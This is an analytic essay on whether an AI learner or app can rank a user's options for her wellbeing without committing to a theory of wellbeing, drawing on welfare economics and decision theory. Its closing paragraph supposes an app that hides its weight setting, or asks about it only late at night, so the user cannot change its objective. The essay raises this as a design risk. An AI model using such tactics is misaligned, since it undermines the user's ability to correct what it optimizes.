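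One could instead require the system to ask people beforehand, and to reject the experience machine because most of them refuse it. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment can't support or refute any theory of wellbeing because it presupposes the desire theory. On Bramble's reading, Nozick's question about plugging in is meant only to bring out the intuition that doing so would not be best for us, and Nozick wrote that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". Baber's objection may therefore miss Nozick, but it does apply to a system that rejects the machine only because people refuse it. The same rule would require the system to plug in anyone who wanted it, and the standard desire theory also implies that this is best for them.

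Endorsing the desire theory doesn't settle what a learner would do with the machine either. Bernheim and colleagues give their planner that theory, but they also assume that people basically want only certain states of mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia notes, a desire theory becomes indistinguishable from a mental state theory if a person's desires are all about mental states. That premise may do little harm in an experiment about sharing a few dollars. But a system that relied on it and could build the machine would rate people as better off inside it, including those who wanted above all to live in the real world.

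## The case that evidence of wellbeing needs no theory of it

A doctor can set a child's broken arm without deciding whether pain is bad for the child in itself or only because the child wants it to stop. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all want the arm set. So even someone who accepts the argument from rankings might think a learner can improve people's lives without choosing a theory of wellbeing, if it has good enough evidence of how their lives are going.

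### Preferences as indicators

Governments use *cost-benefit analysis* to decide, for example, whether to build a bridge. They add up what people would pay for the benefits and compare the total with the costs. These amounts are meant to show what people prefer, and the total is a guide to their wellbeing only if getting what they prefer makes them better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that wellbeing is not preference satisfaction, because preferences can be unselfish or rest on false beliefs. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, extends this conclusion to informed, rational preferences.

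According to Hausman and McPherson's *evidential view*, cost-benefit analysis does not rest on a false theory of wellbeing, because it needs no such theory. It needs only a connection between preferences and wellbeing that makes preferences evidence of wellbeing. If people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what serves them, their preferences will reliably indicate what is good for them, whatever wellbeing consists in.

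Suppose Jill has tried both the bus and the train to work and prefers the train. A hedonist can take this as evidence that the train is more pleasant, and an objective list theorist can take it as evidence that the train leaves her more time for her friends.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions from Hausman's later work for a person's choice to be good evidence of her wellbeing. She must have true beliefs about her options, be a competent judge of what is good for her, and be aiming at her own wellbeing. Suppose a woman drinks something laced with arsenic. She may not know what arsenic is, or she may be too distressed to judge what is good for her. Or she may drink it knowingly, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. Her choice is poor evidence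 of her wellbeing in each case, because it fails a different one of the three conditions.

On this view, preferences matter for policy mainly as evidence of what will benefit people. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that there is little reason to satisfy them when they are not good evidence of this. A learner built on this view would therefore disregard some choices that a learner designed to respect people's choices would follow.

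### What everyone already knows

A learner can't tell whether Jill is a competent judge of her own good without some idea of what is good for her. Hausman accepts this, and says that this idea can come from platitudes, such as the platitude that enjoyment contributes to wellbeing or that illness diminishes it. People who disagree about theories of wellbeing can still agree on these platitudes.

Hersch interprets a platitude as something people commonly agree is good or bad for a person, other things being equal. One example is that a weekend of recreation is better for people than a weekend of work, even if Casey would do better to work instead of going rock climbing on a weekend when working would earn him an extra million dollars. A survey could in principle identify the platitudes, though someone would have to decide which people to ask and how many of them must agree.

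Hersch argues on Hausman's behalf that people's choices are worth studying even if we already have platitudes about what is good for them, because platitudes don't cover everything. They don't cover whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, for example, or whether the law should require everyone to have health insurance. But an analyst can use platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. If people reliably avoid clothes that itch, their choice of fabric probably deserves some trust too. This assumes that people choose as well in the new cases as in the ones the analyst could check, an assumption Hersch grants for the sake of argument.

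Behavioral economists have found that people often make up their preferences as they choose, which makes it harder to defer to those preferences. *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (Hausman, 2022) still recommends using preferences as indicators of wellbeing, but cautiously. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman gives the example of Mary, who is close to being diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what she was eating. Her preference in the morning might be the real one, or, as Hausman notes, she might be someone who loves food and has never quite escaped a strict upbringing.

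He therefore judges choices by prudential rules of thumb, which hold for most people but not for everyone. A cafeteria manager can't know whether displaying healthier food more prominently will help any particular customer, but the change will do little harm and will probably help many customers.

By the same reasoning, an app could lock itself at eleven by default and let users turn the lock off, since most people do better with enough sleep. This would be a sensible policy for a million users, but it would not show that sleep is better for Mara, who could be an exception. A learner that has to rank her evenings still has to judge whether sleep is better for her, whatever is true of most users.

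### Measuring temperature without a theory of heat

People measured temperature for more than two centuries before physicists had a good theory of heat. They began with sensations of hot and cold, and noticed that liquids usually expand when things feel hotter. They then used the expansion of liquids to correct their sensations. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. A defender of the evidential view could hope to measure wellbeing the same way, starting from rough judgments and improving on them.

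Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water. Platitudes about wellbeing can serve the same purpose. If a measure ranked a life of constant agony above a healthy one with good friends, nearly everyone would conclude that the measure was faulty.

Two thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at both fixed points and still differ by several degrees between them, because the liquids don't expand evenly. Measures of wellbeing can likewise agree about agony and friendship but disagree about an evening spent watching videos.

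In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely, so he trusted the air thermometers.

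A learner can apply the same test to Mara's choices and ratings, but both fail it, as the mercury thermometers did. Her choices at noon disagree with her choices at night, and her evening ratings disagree with her morning ones. Passing the test would not be enough either, because a step counter might give very consistent readings and nobody would conclude that it measured how well Mara's life was going.

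Physicists later had a better reason to trust air thermometers. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and air thermometers matched his definition closely. The theory also made predictions that experiments could have disproved, such as the most work an engine could do with a given amount of heat.

Psychology can do part of this job for wellbeing, by explaining how mood, memory and habit make some of Mara's choices and ratings unreliable. But as Zhu showed for choices and brain signals, the data don't depend on the standard an analyst uses to judge outcomes, so no prediction fails if that standard is wrong. To find an error in the standard, people have to argue about cases such as the experience machine and check their judgments against one another. Philosophers develop theories of wellbeing in the same way, and the evidential view was supposed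 to make those theories unnecessary.

The history of thermometers supports starting with rough measures of wellbeing. People knew that boiling water is hotter than ice before Kelvin's work on temperature. But that history gives much less reason to trust rough measures of wellbeing in the middle of the scale, where people measuring temperature eventually had help from a theory they could test.

### Whether preferences are reliable enough

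In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues that the evidential view does not yet solve the problem it was meant to solve. Its defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of wellbeing, or in some other sense the best evidence we have. The best evidence may not be reliable enough. For example, the best available witness to a crime may be right only 60 percent of the time, which is not enough to convict anyone.

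When people are good judges of what is good for them and care about it, their preferences almost by definition indicate what is good for them. But we need evidence of how often people meet both conditions. A learner can't observe wellbeing directly, so it can only check people's preferences against other indicators of wellbeing.

Agreement between two indicators of wellbeing is limited evidence that they are accurate. In the surveys by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. Suppose that in each choice, one of the two options is better for the person. When her choice and her prediction disagree, exactly one of them favors the better option. So even if both are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy can't exceed 91.5 percent (83 percent plus half of the other 17).

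The lower limit is only 8.5 percent, because both could be wrong whenever they agree. If the two are wrong equally often and independently, 83 percent agreement means each is right either about 91 percent or about 9 percent of the time. Platitudes are enough to rule out 9 percent, since people plainly don't choose what is worse for them nine times out of ten.

But the same person makes the choice and the prediction, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who overestimates how much she would enjoy a large house will probably both choose it and expect it to make her happier. If the two indicators agree 83 percent of the time but are both wrong in 30 percent of cases, they are right on average only 61.5 percent of the time. To find out how common shared errors are, the learner would need a third indicator that it already had reason to trust.

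### When platitudes support both measures

Hersch objects that even if preferences are reliable enough, other measures may be too. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how well their lives are going, which supports surveys of life satisfaction. We can also use platitudes to identify cases where people misjudge this. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copy machine reported being happier with their lives as a whole, though everyone knows that a dime makes little difference to a life. So ratings have the same standing as choices, and each is good evidence when its own conditions hold.

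If the conditions hold for only one measure, the evidential view gives a reason to prefer that measure. If they hold for both, or if no platitude can settle whether they hold, it gives no reason to prefer either. Hersch acknowledges that this would hardly matter if measures rarely disagreed, or disagreed only about trivial or very close cases, but he argues that some disagreements are large and important.

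One of his examples is economic growth, which looks much better for people when judged by income than by reported happiness. Prati and Senik's corrected figures suggest that part of that conflict may come from changes in how people use the rating scale. Hersch's other example, a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, is harder to explain this way. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and evaluated the whole experience afterward. Their evaluations had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but a much stronger one with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67).

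The two procedures below are invented. Pain is rated each minute from 0 to 10.

| Procedure | Total pain | Worst pain | Average pain in last 3 minutes | Average of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes at 4, then 3 at 8 | 52 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, then 5 more minutes at 2 | 62 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The longer procedure includes all the pain of the shorter one plus five minutes of mild pain, yet a patient who followed this pattern would remember it as less bad. People can also act on such memories. Consistent with the same pattern, most participants in a related experiment with unpleasant sounds chose a longer sound over a shorter one.

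A defender of preferences could say that anyone who chooses more pain is not a competent judge, so her choice doesn't count. The platitude that less pain is better, other things being equal, seems to support this, but other things may not be equal. A patient may live with the memory for years, and a milder memory may make her dread the next procedure less. It isn't common knowledge whether a milder memory is worth five minutes of mild pain.

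Choices may be easier to measure than feelings, or easier to handle mathematically, and relying on them may show more respect for people's autonomy. Hersch points out that none of these advantages makes choices a better measure of *wellbeing*. He concludes that when measures conflict, policymakers must commit to a theory of wellbeing, decide on practical grounds alone, or stop trying to promote wellbeing through policy.

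This limits how far the evidential view can answer the argument from rankings. A learner can rank a healthy life with good friends above a sick and lonely one without contradicting any major theory, and without its designers having chosen one. But we supposed that Mara's videos are more pleasant and that sleep is better for her health. Platitudes support both enjoyment and health but don't settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. Any ranking of her two evenings still contradicts some theory, and the evidential view doesn't help the learner choose which theory to contradict.

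### Deferring to people's own values

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that policy should promote whatever the people it is meant to help see as good for them. If someone values pleasure, policy should promote her pleasure, and if she values excellence, it should promote that. They call this *pragmatic subjectivism*, because policymakers would act as if people's own views were right without claiming that they are. It relies on *personal welfare values*, a person's values about her own wellbeing, which they consider more robust than preferences. They argue that policy must be justifiable to those it is meant to benefit, and that nobody has better access to what is really good for them.

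Hersch considers this the most promising attempt to do without a theory, but doubts that it succeeds. Haybron and Tiberius say that people's values about their own wellbeing tend not to be radically mistaken, and Hersch asks what standard they could use to know this. Haybron and Tiberius also note that most people, and all the major theories, agree that things like health and enjoyment matter. Hersch replies that if policy is limited to such things, any of the theories would work equally well.

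An appeal to respect can partly avoid the demand for a standard. A doctor may owe it to a patient to follow his wishes even when she thinks he is wrong about his own good, and she can do so without measuring how often patients are wrong. But she would be deferring to him because the decision is his, which doesn't make his wishes better evidence of his wellbeing.

A learner based on this view would need to have settled in advance which of Mara's values concern her own wellbeing. Suppose she values pleasant evenings, being rested, and being dependable for the colleague who needs her in the morning. She may see being dependable as part of living well or only as something she owes her colleague, and Haybron and Tiberius leave open how to tell such values apart. The learner would also need rules for when to ask her and how to weigh her values if she has never weighed them herself.

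### Theories for particular people

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that people rarely need an account of wellbeing as a whole. What "wellbeing" means depends on the context, so researchers can use *mid-level theories*, which apply general theories to particular kinds of people in particular circumstances. Some existing measures are this specific, such as the European Foundation for Osteoporosis's questionnaire for patients with fractured vertebrae, and other researchers' indicators for children in armed conflict and for children bullied at school. People can presumably agree more easily on what matters for someone with a fractured spine than on what matters for everyone.

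Hersch accepts that this is enough for most purposes. A health minister may never need to compare health with education, but a prime minister who divides a budget between them has to if the aim is to improve people's lives overall. A general-purpose AI assistant is in a similar position to the prime minister when Mara asks it how to spend her evenings.

The learner would have to decide which group Mara belongs to and what the theory is for before using a mid-level theory. A theory designed for patients at a sleep clinic would probably favor the lock, while one designed for people with demanding jobs and little leisure might favor the videos. Mara could belong to both groups, and her data don't determine which theory should apply tonight.

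Kreitner similarly suggests that, among the general theories themselves, pleasure, preferences and objective goods could each carry the most weight in some contexts. He admits that saying this is easier than working out which contexts call for which weights.

Hersch's own solution is a compromise that applies to everyone. He takes one central commitment from each family of theories and requires all three, so only *endorsed veridical experiences* count toward wellbeing. An experience qualifies if the person endorses it and what they experience really happens. He compares this to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. One wants a ball, one wants no physical contact and one wants teams, so they settle on volleyball, although it is nobody's favorite.

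Hersch claims only that the account is useful for policy, not that it is true. It excludes pleasures in the experience machine because they are not of real events. It also excludes a researcher's contribution to curing a disease if she never learns of it. Hersch finds this reasonable, but a desire theorist might not if they think the researcher wanted above all to help find a cure. Mara really does watch and experience the videos, but she endorses doing so when she considers it at night and not when she considers it at noon. A learner using this account would still need to know which of these views counts, and how to compare a pleasant evening with a restful night if Mara endorses both.

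### Welfare that is not wellbeing

On Thoma's broader reading of "welfare", an economist can measure welfare without measuring wellbeing. She discusses the economist Robert Sugden, who thinks economists should address their recommendations to citizens instead of the state, and show each citizen that a proposal serves her interests as she sees them. Someone could accept Sugden's view and still believe that hedonism is the true theory of wellbeing.

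The argument from rankings then doesn't apply. Suppose a hedonist designs an app that follows Mara's own view and helps her get to bed. He isn't acting as if hedonism were false, because he can think that she would be better off with the videos and that the decision is hers. But the app's ranking no longer measures how well her life is going, so nobody could use it to tell whether the app had made her better off.

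This app would still need an assumption about which of her attitudes deserve deference. Thoma suggests deferring to a person's *ends*, such as snacks that are cheap, healthy and tasty, and correcting her choices only when there is clear evidence that she is mistaken about how to achieve those ends. Someone who wants all three may have no exact view about how much health is worth in money. If her choice between two snacks depends on which is at eye level, either choice may be a permissible way to balance her ends, and there may be no fact about which snack serves them better.

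Thoma also questions the distinction between ends and means. If we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it is not obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it. A learner that deferred on both would let the vegetarian in the cafeteria take her inferior dessert without telling her that the mince pie contains no meat, unless it considered telling her compatible with deference.

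Unless there is clear evidence that Mara is mistaken at noon or at night, an app that follows Thoma's approach should leave open whether watching or sleeping is better for her. It could let her decide each day, but its designers would have to choose when to ask. She will usually accept a lock for that night if the app asks at noon, but keep watching if it waits until one in the morning.

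## Ways for a learner to assume less

A learner that ranks Mara's evenings needs a bridging assumption, but it doesn't have to rely on a single theory of wellbeing. It could divide its confidence among several theories or act only when they agree. It could also let people choose the assumption themselves, or stop aiming at wellbeing and give them more options instead. Each approach leaves the designers with less to decide, though they still have to make some choices.

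### Spreading credence over several theories

Suppose the learner has a credence of 0.4 in hedonism, 0.3 in global desire theory and 0.3 in an objective list theory that puts health first. It scores both of Mara's possible evenings under each theory, weights the scores by its credences, and picks the evening with the higher expected wellbeing. The scores here are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Watching | Sleeping |
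|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.4 | 8 | 3 |
| Global desire theory | 0.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Objective list | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected wellbeing | | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Expected wellbeing if the list's scores double | | 7.4 | 8.1 |

Watching comes out ahead because more is at stake if hedonism is true, even though the theories that favor sleep have a combined credence of 0.6. The main attraction of this method is that it takes the stakes into account. But multiplying the objective list's scores by 1.25 would be enough to put sleeping ahead.

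Doubling the scores changes neither an objective list theorist's ranking of the evenings nor her belief that one gain is twice as large as another. So her theory doesn't determine whether a point of health would be as large a gain if she is right as a point of pleasure would be if the hedonist is right. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

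A learner could try to treat the theories equally by giving them all the same range. If the worse of tonight's two options scores 0 and the better scores 10 under every theory, sleeping wins by 6 to 4. But 0 and 10 could instead stand for the worst and best evenings of Mara's year. Suppose tonight's options span that whole range for pleasure, but only three-tenths of it under the other two theories. Watching then gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 and loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it wins. Both rules seem fair, and nothing in the three theories supports one over the other, so the choice of a common scale is a separate assumption.

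Economists have a similar problem when they add up the wellbeing of different people. In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) points out that a planner who ranks taxes by total utility must first choose numbers to represent each person's ranking of income and leisure. That choice can affect which tax looks better even if everyone's preferences are known and identical.

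The designers must also set the credences, which will not change however long the learner watches Mara. Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, repeats a warning from the statistician James Berger that a Bayesian analysis can satisfy the axioms of rationality and still be terrible in practice if it starts from an inappropriate prior.

### Acting only where the theories agree

If the learner acts only when every theory on its list ranks the same option highest, it needs neither credences nor a common scale, because it uses only each theory's ranking. Suppose a fault in the app makes the volume jump painfully. All three theories rank fixing it above leaving it, so the learner can recommend the fix. The theories rank Mara's late-night watching and sleeping differently, so the learner reports that watching may be better or worse for her than sleeping. It can't report that watching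 is between 3 points worse and 5 points better, because those figures come from different theories and combining them would require a common scale.

Adding a theory to the list can reduce the number of questions on which all the theories agree, but never increase it. Suppose there is a common view on every question, and each theory has a 90 percent chance of matching it, independently of the others. Two theories will then agree on 82 percent of questions, five on 59 percent, ten on 35 percent and twenty on 12 percent. Philosophers test real theories of wellbeing against many of the same cases, so the theories are not independent, and agreement among them should fall more slowly.

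But a single eccentric theory can block almost everything. Someone who thinks discomfort is good for people would object even to fixing the volume. The designers have to keep such theories off the list, so they must decide which theories are eccentric and which are only unpopular. Manski describes the same limit in decision theory generally. A planner starts with a list of possibilities, which can include different views of what to maximize, and treats anything not on the list as impossible.

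Manski's work on taxes shows how much an analyst may have to assume to narrow a range. He simulated a population that switches from a tax whose rate rises with income to a flat tax of 25 percent. He calculated what an analyst who knew people's wages and how much they worked under the old tax could predict about revenue under the flat tax. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

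| What the analyst assumes | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
| People want more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Within each of two broad wage groups, preferences don't vary with wages | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences fit a standard formula | $6,883 to $10,444 |

The old tax raised $7,652 per person, so even under all three assumptions the analyst can't tell whether the flat tax would raise more. Manski also tried assuming that everyone in a wage group substitutes leisure for income equally readily. He could reject that assumption because it conflicted with the simulated choices. There is no such test for an assumption about which of Mara's choices count.

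Ranking the two taxes by welfare is harder than predicting revenue, because people who would make the same choices under both taxes can still gain or lose different amounts from the switch. Manski concludes that economists don't know enough about preferences to rank tax policies credibly.

### When the theories disagree

A learner that reports no verdict on Mara's late nights still affects them. Leaving the app as it is favors watching if the app plays one video after another until she stops it, and sleep if it waits for her to choose each video.

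A planner who has to act without agreement can use a rule such as *minimax regret*. The planner works out the most that each option could lose compared with the best alternative, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2024) applies the rule to the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in which 67 percent of the children who received preschool later finished high school, compared with 49 percent of those who didn't. A planner who cares only about graduation can require preschool or let parents choose.

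The experiment doesn't show how parents would choose. If they always chose what was worse for their child, the graduation rate could be as low as 16 percent, the smallest possible share of children who would graduate with or without preschool. If they always chose what was better, it could be as high as 100 percent. Compared with letting parents choose, requiring preschool could therefore lower the graduation rate by up to 33 points or raise it by up to 51. Minimax regret favors the requirement because its largest possible shortfall is smaller.

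Now suppose the planner assumes that parents either choose perfectly or choose in a way unrelated to what would help their child. In the worst case, they all decline preschool and 49 percent of the children graduate. Letting parents choose can then be at most 18 points worse, so the rule now favors free choice, even though the experimental results are the same.

In a January 2026 revision, Manski and Sheshinski argue that planners rarely know enough about people's preferences and mistakes to find the best policy. They advise planners to work with the partial knowledge they have instead of adding assumptions they can't support. A planner who follows this sensible advice still has to choose a decision rule, and in Mara's case, minimax regret again requires the common scale. By the original scores, she could lose at most 3 points by watching and 5 by sleeping, so the rule favors watching. If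 the list's scores double, she could lose 6 by watching but still only 5 by sleeping, so the rule favors sleep.

### Letting people choose the assumption

The app could instead let Mara choose which measure of wellbeing it uses, such as her feelings in the moment, her ratings the next morning, or her health. Two users with opposite views of wellbeing could then each have the app follow their own view, and the designers would not have to say which is right.

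But Mara may choose the morning ratings at noon and switch to her feelings in the moment at one in the morning. She then has the same conflict about the setting that she had about the videos. If her latest choice always counts, the app will follow her night choice every night. Making each new setting wait 24 hours, with the option to cancel, may not resolve the conflict, because she can cancel at night what she requested at noon, and vice versa. If she keeps doing so, the app stays on the setting it started with, which may depend on what time of day she first opened it.

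The designers could prevent these reversals by making her first choice permanent, but then she couldn't correct it after further thought. So even if they let her choose the setting, they have to decide when she may change it.

Mara may not know better than the designers which assumption suits her. Manski and Sheshinski describe a similar question in medicine, whether doctors should follow official guidelines or their own judgment. Some guidelines on preventing breast cancer rely on a calculator that estimates risk from eight facts about the patient. The patient's doctor may know more, such as how old her relatives were when they developed the disease. Yet psychologists have repeatedly found that statistical formulas predict better than clinicians, even when the clinicians have extra information.

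Manski and Sheshinski point out that these studies compare only predictions of illness, while the best treatment also depends on what the patient values. Researchers could compare the predictions because each patient either develops the disease or doesn't. No later event will show whether Mara should have gone by her evenings or her mornings, so researchers can't test her choice of setting the same way. The case for letting her choose needs another basis, such as the fact that it is her life.

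When one system serves everyone, the public could choose the assumption. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, recalls the economist Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, should supply the value judgments behind a policy analysis. But the United States Constitution commits the government to promoting the general welfare without defining it, and citizens disagree about what the general welfare requires. According to Manski, economists therefore supply the judgments themselves, and sometimes pick ones that justify policies they already favor.

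He adds that people may also have preferences about how to combine everyone's preferences, so the voting rule can be as controversial as the question on the ballot. Suppose the app's users form three equal groups with these rankings:

- Feelings in the moment, then morning ratings, then health.
- Morning ratings, then health, then feelings in the moment.
- Health, then feelings in the moment, then morning ratings.

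Two-thirds of users prefer feelings to morning ratings, two-thirds prefer morning ratings to health, and two-thirds prefer health to feelings. If the organizers hold a vote between two of the assumptions and then put the winner against the third, the assumption that enters last will win, so the organizers can determine the result by choosing the order. They must also decide who may vote and when to vote again, and users who lose will have an app that follows an assumption they reject.

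### Enlarging people's opportunities instead

Robert Sugden proposes that economists stop judging which outcomes are better for people and instead try to widen the options open to them. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) examines this proposal in detail. On Sugden's criterion, one policy gives a person more opportunity than another if it offers everything the other does plus something else she might conceivably want. More opportunity is good for her even if her preferences keep changing, because she can act on whatever preferences she has at the time. A learner that followed Sugden could add music to the video app without knowing whether watching or sleeping is better for Mara.

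The criterion gives no answer when a policy replaces one option with another. If one version of the app has videos and music and another has videos and podcasts, neither offers everything the other does. Counting the options would favor ten nearly identical videos over two very different activities. To avoid this, the learner would have to judge how different the options are, and Fumagalli argues that this is hard without knowing what people prefer. Sugden wants to define opportunity without referring to preferences. He accepts that it can't be measured directly, but suggests that real income is a good enough guide where markets are competitive. Fumagalli replies that markets often aren't competitive. Income would also be a poor guide to how a change to a free app affects people's opportunities.

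The lock is a difficult case for Sugden because it gives Mara another option at noon, but she uses it to remove an option at night. Sugden holds that an opportunity to restrict one's future opportunities has no value. He thinks a responsible person identifies with all her actions, past, present and future, whether or not her preferences are consistent. He grants some exceptions, but Fumagalli replies that people often restrict themselves after careful thought.

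Mara usually accepts the lock, yet Sugden's criterion gives the app no reason to offer it. The criterion was supposed to be neutral between her conflicting preferences, but here it favors the ones she has at night.

Fumagalli also objects that extra options can make people worse off, for example by making decisions more stressful or exposing people to addiction. If everyone in a group gains the option to cheat, cooperation that benefited them all may break down. These objections are weaker if the aim is no longer wellbeing, and Sugden has written that opportunity comes before welfare. But a designer who wants to know whether the app is good for Mara would then need another method.

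Fumagalli offers a qualified defense of relying on the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned well. He argues that economists can reconstruct such preferences without positing an inner rational agent, and that people's choices are rarely too inconsistent for this. The approach also does not require interfering with people for their own good, because economists can also respect their autonomy. He acknowledges that reconstructing preferences requires normative premises, but so does deciding what counts as an opportunity and why it is valuable.

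He is right that Sugden doesn't escape normative premises, but this defense helps little with Mara. She may be well informed at both noon and night, and the learner would still have to decide which of her choices came from good reasoning. Thoma argues more modestly that Sugden's attack on hidden, consistent preferences doesn't force economists to rank only sets of options, because Bernheim and Rangel's method can still judge outcomes where a person's choices agree.

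### Fixed and provisional premises

All four approaches start from premises that nobody learned from Mara's behavior. They differ in who can replace those premises later.

| Approach | What the designers fix in advance | What can change later | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread credence over theories | The theories, the credences and a common scale | Any of these, if someone argues for a change | The designers |
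| Act only on agreement | The list of theories, and what happens when they disagree | The list and the fallback | The designers |
| Let people choose | The assumptions on offer, whose choice counts, and when | The assumption in use | The person or the voters |
| Enlarge opportunities | What counts as an option, and that having more is better | What the person does with her options | The person |

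A premise is *provisional* if someone has a practical way to replace it, and *fixed* if nobody does. Whether a premise is fixed doesn't depend on how confident the learner is. If nobody can change the learner's credence of 0.3 in global desire theory, that credence is a fixed premise, even though it expresses uncertainty. An app that relies entirely on Mara's morning ratings has a provisional premise if she can tell it to use something else. Her behavior doesn't show that either premise is right, but if she comes to think the app is judging her life by the wrong standard, she can change the standard.

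A system that updates on data does not necessarily open its premises to revision. Suppose the app starts to follow Mara's noon choices once her answers show that she underestimates how tired she will be. Its advice has changed, but it still applies the rule that a choice based on a bad forecast should be discounted, and that rule stays fixed unless someone can replace it.

A system can also turn a provisional premise into a fixed one. Suppose the app gives Mara's evening rating a weight of 0.6 and her morning rating 0.4, so watching scores 5.8 and sleeping scores 5.4. If she swaps the weights, the app will start encouraging her to go to bed, which scores 0.4 points a night less by the old weights. An app that maximized its score by the old weights would therefore do better if she never found the setting, or if it asked her about it only at one in the morning. Designers who want her to be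 able to change the weights have to rule out such tactics separately, because they raise the score the app is maximizing.
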